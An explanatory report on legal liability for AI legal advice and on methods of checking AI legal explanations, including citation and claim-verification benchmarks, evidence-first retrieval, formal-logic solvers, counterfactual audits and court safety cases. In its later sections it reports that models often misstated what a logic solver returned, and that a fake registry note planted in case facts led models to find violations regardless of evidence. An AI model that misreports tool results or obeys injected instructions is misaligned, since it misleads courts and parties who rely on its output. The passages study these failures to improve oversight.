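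Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*). In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending in October.

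Much of the argument concerns intent. OpenAI says ChatGPT predicts words and cannot know about a settlement or intend to breach it. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly monitored the chats. Nippon Life also quotes OpenAI's description of AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice. But those positions are compatible, since a reference book can help people get justice without intending anything. For a wrong deadline, the better question is whether the company took reasonable care, which does not depend on the model's intent.

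Kalish considers Illinois's 1917 statute barring corporations from providing legal services the obvious one to apply. Nippon Life instead relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals, so OpenAI could win on that point without the court deciding whether the 1917 statute covers chatbots. Nippon Life was also Dela Torre's opponent, not a user whom ChatGPT had misled. A ruling that ChatGPT practised law might help someone in Mr Hale's position argue that OpenAI owed him a lawyer's duty of care, but the claims about the settlement and abuse of process would not help him.

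In England, people harmed by a chatbot's legal advice mostly cannot rely on rules against unlicensed legal practice. The *Legal Services Act 2007* reserves certain activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and appearing in court, but ordinary legal advice is not one of them. A company therefore needs no licence to offer English users a chatbot that advises on legal deadlines.

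### New York's chatbot bill

A New York bill, S7263, would let misled users sue a chatbot's "proprietor". It would bar the proprietor from allowing the chatbot to give a substantive response that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, explains that a proprietor is anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology to others. OpenAI would therefore be the proprietor of ChatGPT, but a company that built an advice service on OpenAI's model would be the proprietor of that service.

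A New York bill would let users sue chatbot proprietors for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. A notice that the chatbot is not human would not protect the proprietor, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The bill reached its third reading in the state Senate on 4 March 2026, but the law firm Dechert noted that it still had to pass both chambers and go to the governor.

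A committee of the New York State Bar Association supports the bill in *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues against it. The article accepts that a chatbot posing as a lawyer is a real problem, but argues that the bill covers much more than that and leaves courts to guess where information ends and legal practice begins.

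Mr Hale's question shows how hard it is to separate legal information from legal advice. "The limit for contract claims is six years" is information that any library could supply. "You have until August 2027" applies the law to his facts, and a court could easily call that legal advice. A cautious provider might therefore allow only the general answer. That would have been safer for Mr Hale than a wrong date, but a correct date would have helped him most.

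### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union is about to make software companies liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The new rules cover products that companies first sell or supply after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products* (2024). The full text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a law firm with a branded chatbot.

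An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence they have ordered it to disclose. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

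These rules would suit a claim about a wrong deadline, except that they do not cover purely financial loss. The directive compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. It covers financial loss only when that loss follows from one of these kinds of damage, such as wages lost through an injury. If Mr Hale lived in France and lost €8,000 because of a chatbot's answer, the directive would give him nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the client.

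This limit exists mainly because product liability law is about safety. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the stated aim is to protect their health and property. The directive leaves other kinds of loss to contract and negligence law, which each country can keep. Strict liability for financial loss could also become enormous. A single faulty charger might burn down one house, but one wrong sentence about a deadline could reach thousands of people with claims of very different value, and the company could not limit its liability by contract.

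Even a claim for a listed kind of damage might fail, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, a reader was hurt after a newspaper mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's provider would argue that a wrong legal explanation is also information. A claimant could answer that the defect is in the software that generated it. The directive does not settle which argument is right.

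The directive does not apply in England because the United Kingdom has left the EU. The *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which implemented the previous directive, does not cover purely financial loss either.

### Whether developers should pay

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in national courts, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new approach. The Parliament debated the matter that October. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said the AI Act was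 already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for how companies build and run their systems, and a fine under it would not compensate anyone who lost a claim.

The economic case for making developers pay is that they can prevent errors most cheaply and spread the cost of those that remain. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about deadlines a year, and one answer in 1,000 costs someone a claim worth £4,000. The total loss is £4 million. If £1 million of extra testing would halve the errors, a developer that had to pay for them would save £2 million in compensation and be £1 million better off. A developer that did not have to pay would have less reason to do the testing. A developer that had to pay could also recover the original £4 million by charging £4 an answer, which most users could afford more easily than a few could afford to lose £4,000.

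The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the chatbot also helps 5,000 people win £4,000 each on claims they would otherwise have let lapse. Its answers are then worth £20 million, five times the harm they do, but that money goes to the users. A developer that offers the service free and has to pay the £4 million might stop answering legal questions, or tell everyone to see a lawyer. People who can afford a lawyer would lose little, but Ms Reed, the invented debtor from earlier, would lose the only help she had. Many people are in her position. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants.

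Nobody has good evidence on how many developers would withdraw, and all these figures are invented. A rule based on carelessness would reduce the risk. A developer would pay only if it had skipped tests that would have caught the error at reasonable cost, such as running a few hundred common questions about time limits before each release. Some people would still go uncompensated, but the developer could keep its costs down by testing instead of refusing to answer. Courts could borrow the directive's presumptions so that users could prove their case without understanding the model.

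### Garfield AI and licensed automation

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield AI, a law firm in England that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Authorisation took eight months, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

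Mr Hale could upload his contract and invoice. Garfield would check whether the claim was in time and whether the customer seemed solvent, then offer to send a reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the customer still did not pay, Garfield could prepare the claim and the papers for trial. Mr Hale would have to approve each step.

The system cannot propose case law, which removes the most obvious source of fabricated authority. Philip Young, the firm's co-founder, told Thomas (2026, *Future of law*) that a rule-based program has overall control and that a lawyer checks documents written with a language model before they are sent. But such a system can still calculate a deadline from the wrong date, and a client who approves the result may not know enough to notice the mistake.

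Just over a year after authorisation, Garfield won its first trial, for a freelance HR consultant with £7,000 in unpaid fees. She used Garfield for all the work before the hearing, where a barrister argued the case. Young told Legal Futures, for *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, that the consultant could not afford lawyers, so there would have been no case without Garfield. The Law Gazette reports that, according to the firm, users have started more than 600 claims and it has recovered £500,000 for them. These figures show that people use the service and that it can work, but they do not measure how often its advice is wrong.

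Licensing has made legal help cheaper here without leaving the client to bear all the risk, but only for a narrow kind of claim. Garfield acts for creditors, so Ms Reed could not use it to defend herself. The SRA has since authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which is starting with immigration law. LawFairy follows encoded legal rules and does not use generative AI, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*.

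If Garfield gave Mr Hale the wrong deadline, Mr Hale would know whom to sue and that the firm had insurance, but he might still have to prove carelessness. Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed by Thomas, doubts that existing complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. Young says that lawyers now rarely need to change Garfield's work and that human review may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He may be right about accuracy, but if the firm stopped reviewing documents, a client could no longer point to a solicitor who should have noticed the wrong date. The client would have to show that the firm had designed or tested the system carelessly.

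## Methods of checking AI legal explanations and how well they work

Software can do some of the checking that busy lawyers and judges skip and people without lawyers often cannot do. But each method finds some faults and misses others. A court that plans to use one system in thousands of cases also needs evidence of how well the system, its users and the checks work together.

### Searching for false citations

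Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts to measure how well AI systems find false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements of holdings that language models wrote for Dahl and colleagues' earlier study.

The table shows how many errors of each type two systems found when tested. One was GPT-5, with tools to look up citations in CourtListener, open and search judgments, and search the web. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools.

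| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented a series of law reports | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Gave one case another case's name or number | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | Swapped a word or two for synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | Altered what the case held, or used a model's wrong statement of it | 83.2% | 66.4% |

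Recall is the share of all errors that a system finds. GPT-5's recall was 84.4%, compared with 58.2% when it had no tools. Precision is the share of a system's warnings that point to a real error. GPT-5's was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. The F1 score combines the two measures and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

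For GPT-5 this gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ 1.252, or 55.0%. The best F1 Liu and colleagues report is Claude Code's, at 68.8%. Claude Code found 62.8% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a missed fabrication does far more harm than a false alarm, so the higher F1 doesn't make Claude Code the better choice for a lawyer.

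GPT-5 scored perfectly on the first two types, but the published percentages imply that the test contained only about 90 such errors, so its true miss rate could still be around 3%. The invented citations may also have been too easy to catch, since they named law reports that don't exist, whereas a chatbot can invent a case in a real series, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. The false quotations, however, were probably harder to catch than most false quotations in practice, because a changed word is less conspicuous than a made-up sentence.

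Many false alarms arise because free databases are incomplete. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener. The test included 132 real citations that were missing from this database. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. Page numbers are a particular problem because they often come from commercial publishers. The same tools might well do better in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001.

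CourtListener also doesn't record whether a case is still good law, so a citation can pass all these checks even if a later court has overruled the decision.

### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a chatbot writes a brief with 40 citations and fabricates 6.57% of them, as GPT-5.1 did in Liu and colleagues' drafting experiment. On average the brief contains about 2.6 fabricated citations and 37.4 real ones. If each citation has the same independent chance of being fabricated, 93% of such briefs contain at least one. The benchmark results give a rough estimate of what each checker would do with the brief:

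| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations missed | Close to 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| False alarms, checking only whether cases exist | 1 | 0.4 |
| False alarms, checking pages, quotations and holdings too | 14 | 2 |

The first row uses each checker's recall on non-existent citations and mismatched names. The second row assumes that CourtListener lacks 10% of the real cases, that each checker wrongly flags those missing cases at its benchmark rate, and that no checker flags a real case that is in the database.

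The third row relies on overall precision. The published percentages imply that the test contained 314 errors and GPT-5 found 265 of them. At 40.8% precision, it must also have raised about 385 false alarms. If the test excerpts had the average number of citations, it raised about 37 false alarms per 100 correct citations.

A lawyer using a full check by GPT-5 would look into about 17 warnings and probably find every fabricated case. Claude Code would produce only four or five warnings, but between one in six and one in three briefs would still contain a fabricated citation afterwards.

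An ordinary program could also look up each citation and compare the case names without using a language model. This would leave about six citations to check by hand: the 2.6 fabricated ones and nearly four real ones that the database lacks. The program is a better first check than either AI system for someone who only wants to know whether the cases exist, but it wouldn't show whether they support the argument.

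### Checking a claim against the judgment

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a real judgment supports a claim. Its benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Each model received the full decision and one claim, and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and six of the seven models reached at least 90%.

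The models were worse at noticing missing support than contradictions. On average, they labelled as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't address. They did worst on claims that introduced a precedent absent from the decision, labelling only 72% of these correctly. A model can refute a claim with one conflicting passage, but it has to rule out every passage to establish that support is missing.

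Some of these errors are debatable. In one case, the decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim described the crime as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The description is legally accurate, but those words don't appear in the decision, so the benchmark counts the answer "supported" as a mistake. Many lawyers would accept the claim, but a model that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong or out of date.

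Gemini 3 Flash's score may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used that model to build the benchmark. The next two models scored 95% and 94%, so the general result doesn't depend on Gemini's score.

PARCEL's scores are much higher than those in the citation benchmark, mainly because Demir and Canbaz supplied the source. The choice of measure doesn't explain the gap, since Gemini's average F1 was also 0.97. In the citation benchmark, Liu and colleagues' systems had to pick out each citation, find the case, open the right document and locate the passage before they could compare anything. If four such stages each succeeded 95% of the time, all four would succeed only 81% of the time. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although a typical excerpt had only two citations, and it reached its limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of excerpts.

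A lawyer or court that can obtain the judgments should therefore give them to the model instead of making it search. If a chatbot told Ms Reed that, under *Doyle*, time runs from the first missed payment, she too could download the judgment, give it to a model and ask whether the judgment supports that rule. This kind of error is easier to catch because the judgment contradicts the claim. She could also ask a second model from another company. Only eight of the 3,396 claims misled all seven models, while 290 misled at least three.

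### Finding the quotation before writing the answer

A system can also prevent some errors by finding its evidence before it writes. Many chatbots write an answer and its citations together, or add sources afterwards. The Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built for debt cases in Los Angeles, works in the opposite order:

1. Software converts the case file, about 55 pages on average, into text and splits it by page.
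2. For each legal requirement, the system retrieves the four or ten pages that best match the question.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
4. An ordinary program looks for each quotation or table in the file. It replaces the model's version with the exact original text and discards anything it can't find.
5. The model writes its recommendation and explanation from the evidence that remains, with links to the original pages.

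The fourth step makes invented quotations very unlikely, because a program checks each quotation and the model cannot change the result. It would probably have stopped the invented testimony in the New Mexico murder appeal, since a search of the transcript would have found no such words. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which finding the evidence first also led to fewer unsupported claims.

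The other steps can still go wrong. The model may misread a genuine quotation, and the assistant still gave some wrong recommendations in the trial with law students. The search in the second step could also miss a relevant page. If it doesn't retrieve page 48, where a late payment appears, the explanation will have accurate quotations and the wrong answer. The researchers report that such failures were rare, but they judged this on the 20 cases they had used to develop the system.

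### Checking the reasoning with formal logic

Even accurate quotations can lead to a wrong inference. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied checks that translate a text into formal logic and pass it to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. Let *P* be the premises and *H* the conclusion:

- *H* follows from *P* if "*P* and not *H*" is impossible.
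- *P* contradicts *H* if "*P* and *H*" is impossible.
- Otherwise, *P* does not settle the question.

The solver would reject the faulty explanation that Ms Reed's payment restarted time for only £20 of her debt. The premises would include her payment and the rule in section 29(5) that a payment restarts time for the whole debt, and these contradict the explanation's conclusion.

This approach works very well where the law is mostly arithmetic. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had language models turn American tax forms into programs, with a separate function for each box. They ran each program on completed tax returns, compared every box with the correct value and had the model rewrite any function that got its box wrong. They then tested the finished program on 51 returns that accountants had written independently. The program built with GPT-6 got all of them right.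 When GPT-6 calculated returns itself, it got 38% right, or 66% with web search.

A perfect score on 51 returns is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The choice of model also mattered, since the same method scored 85% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 0% with a small Qwen model. A court would therefore have to test each program separately.

Part of limitation law is calculation by fixed rules, as on a tax form. A tested program could reliably add six years to a date and restart the count after a payment, but someone would still have to decide which date matters and enter the payment.

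Contracts are much harder to translate. Wang and colleagues used clauses from confidentiality agreements and compared the solver's answers with labels that people had assigned under the strict definitions above. The answers matched the labels between 42.1% and 74.5% of the time, depending on which of five language models did the translating. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

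One reason is that lawyers rely on unstated assumptions. Suppose a clause says that the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other side disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for the purposes stated in the agreement, but that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they moved 71 from "follows" to "not settled".

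The translation can also add rules that aren't in the contract, such as a duty that continues after the agreement ends. The solver then produces a valid proof from a false premise, and the proof's formality may make the error more convincing.

Most worryingly, when the researchers asked models to run the solver and report its answer, the models often gave an answer that the solver did not produce when the researchers ran it. The rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for OpenAI's open-weight model to 52.5% for Qwen. A court that uses such a check should therefore run the solver separately and keep its output.

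In *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) propose a more modest use. When a conclusion doesn't follow, the system would find the smallest assumption that would make it follow and prompt a lawyer to check whether the law or the context supplies it. In the example above, the lawyer would check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. This would focus the lawyer's time on the doubtful step, but it is still only a proposal.

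### Missing and conflicting facts

A solver can't take account of a fact that nobody has entered. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested a simpler check in which the model reviews the facts separately from answering the question. They altered 91 American tax problems by either removing a necessary number or adding a contradiction, such as describing a couple as filing both jointly and separately.

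The four most accurate models generally declined to answer when a number was missing. When the facts conflicted, they gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time, with no warning. When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Withholding an answer whenever this check found a conflict reduced accuracy on sound problems by at most about five percentage points.

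This check takes little work, and courts could easily add it. It might catch a conflict between a claim in a defence that Ms Reed had paid nothing since 2019 and a bank statement showing her £20 payment.

It would help much less if nobody mentioned the payment, because a story about an old debt seems complete without one, whereas a tax problem that omits income is visibly incomplete. A chatbot that advises the public could instead list the facts that would reverse its answer and ask the user about each one.

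### Auditing a court's system for unfaithful reasons

None of these checks shows whether the stated reasons produced the answer. For that, a court would need a counterfactual audit, like the swap tests that Sadhu and colleagues ran on about 30 cases at a time, but with more cases and more control over the system:

- A separate copy of the exact system in use, including its instructions and document search, so that tests can't affect real cases.
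- Pairs of closed cases that differ in one legally important feature, such as whether the debtor made a payment. Lawyers should agree beforehand that the right answers differ.
- Pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question or the debtor's name.
- Repeated runs of each version, to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation.
- A pass mark set before the audit starts.

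If the system's answer changed correctly in 90% of pairs, a test with 30 pairs would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. About 140 pairs would reduce it to five. Running both versions of each of the 140 pairs ten times would take 2,800 runs, which a computer can do quickly and which would probably cost less than paying lawyers to prepare the pairs.

The audit should also test how the model responds to hidden instructions. Sadhu and colleagues added a fake registry note to the facts of human rights cases, telling the model to find a violation whatever the evidence. Five models then found a violation in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. They had often found one without the note too, but their verdicts changed in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. A dishonest party could put a similar note in a court filing.

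Worledge and colleagues have already tested one irrelevant feature, the defendant's name. They ran 155 debt cases through the Default Assistant eight times each, using names associated with different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This is reassuring, but individual answers could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the averages. The researchers also did not test other clues to race, such as addresses.

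An audit of this kind measures a system's general behaviour. It can't prove why the system gave Ms Reed a particular answer, and it can detect only the influences someone thought to test. If a judge edits the draft, the audit doesn't cover the judge's reasons.

### Trials before use

Ho and Martin propose that the American federal judiciary run its own secure test environment, or "playground". Judges and staff could give the same research question to several leading models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research. Testing could start with public records only. The system would record the model and version used, because a later update could change the results.

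The contracts would forbid companies from keeping judges' questions or training models on them. Companies would also have to report security incidents and important changes to their models. Ho and Martin want to limit companies' ability to give judges a different product from the one everyone else gets. They point out that Uber once showed police regulators a version of its app with phantom cars that never arrived.

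The cost seems manageable. Stanford runs a similar environment for nearly 40,000 students and staff with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. South Korea's Supreme Court, by comparison, has spent more than $7 million developing its own model.

The playground would be a good way for judges to learn how models fail, but it would not provide assurance by itself. Judges would try whatever questions interest them, which would not give courts an error rate, and Ho and Martin do not propose publishing the results. Courts could fix both problems by running a standard set of cases, scoring the answers and letting outsiders examine the results.

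The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims and lets them correct the summary, then drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review and sign.

Letting the parties correct the summary is probably the best part of this design, because they know the facts and may notice an omission before anyone decides the case.

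The human arbitrator's review is a less certain protection. Mistakes may be harder to discover than in court because arbitration is usually private. American courts also rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision for a legal error.

### Logs, audits and incident reports

Once a court starts using a system, the system's logs should record the model version, the documents retrieved, the draft and every change the reviewer made. They should also record whether the reviewer opened the cited sources, which JudgeGPT's logs in Pakistan did not. If the logs showed that a clerk had accepted 500 recommendations in a row without opening a source, the court would know that the clerk was no longer checking them against the sources.

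Logs record what reviewers did but not whether they were right. To check that, independent lawyers could reread a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. In Los Angeles, a careful reading took the research assistants 14.1 minutes, and three people read each file. At that rate, auditing 1,000 cases would take about 700 hours. If the audit found ten major defects, the true rate of such defects would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

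Incident reports are cheaper, but few would come from undefended debt cases because the debtor is not there to complain. They are more useful for warning other courts. If an update makes a tool misread dates, every court that uses the tool needs to know quickly.

### A safety argument for a default-judgment assistant

In industries such as nuclear power and railways, operators write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A court could do the same for the Default Assistant. The main claim might be that, when Los Angeles court staff use it to review default judgment requests from debt buyers, fewer than 1% of requests lead to a judgment with a major defect. The argument would then need several steps:

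| Step | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The checklist covers the important legal requirements | Judges, court lawyers and academics helped to prepare it | Some judges are considering stricter rules on hearsay evidence |
| The assistant applies the checklist accurately | It was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement | A new model or new types of document could change this |
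| Staff can check each recommendation | A program finds every quotation in the file | The search may miss a relevant page |
| Staff using the assistant reject claims with major defects | Law students rejected nine out of 11 | **Weakest step: very few cases, and no court staff** |
| The assistant is equally accurate for different groups | Changing defendants' names made little difference | Addresses and spending patterns could still matter |
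| The court will notice if results get worse | Logs and independent rereading | The court would have to pay for both |

The fourth step is the weakest because the main claim depends on it and the evidence for it is thin. With nine rejections out of 11, the true rejection rate could be from about 48% to 98%. Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year. If 4% have a major defect, as in the researchers' audit, staff would wrongly approve between about 30 and 620 claims a year. The main claim allows fewer than 300, so the evidence doesn't establish it.

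A court that promised only that the assistant would be no worse than the present system would be setting a low standard, although that claim would be easier to prove. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, and the court had granted all six.

Better evidence for the fourth step would require many more defective claims. If staff caught about 80% of them, the court would need roughly 250 defective claims to measure that rate to within five percentage points. At a defect rate of 4%, finding that many would mean examining more than 6,000 ordinary requests, and reading them all carefully once would take over 1,400 hours in total. The researchers' planned year-long study in the court could cover enough cases, but only if someone independently rereads the claims that staff approve.
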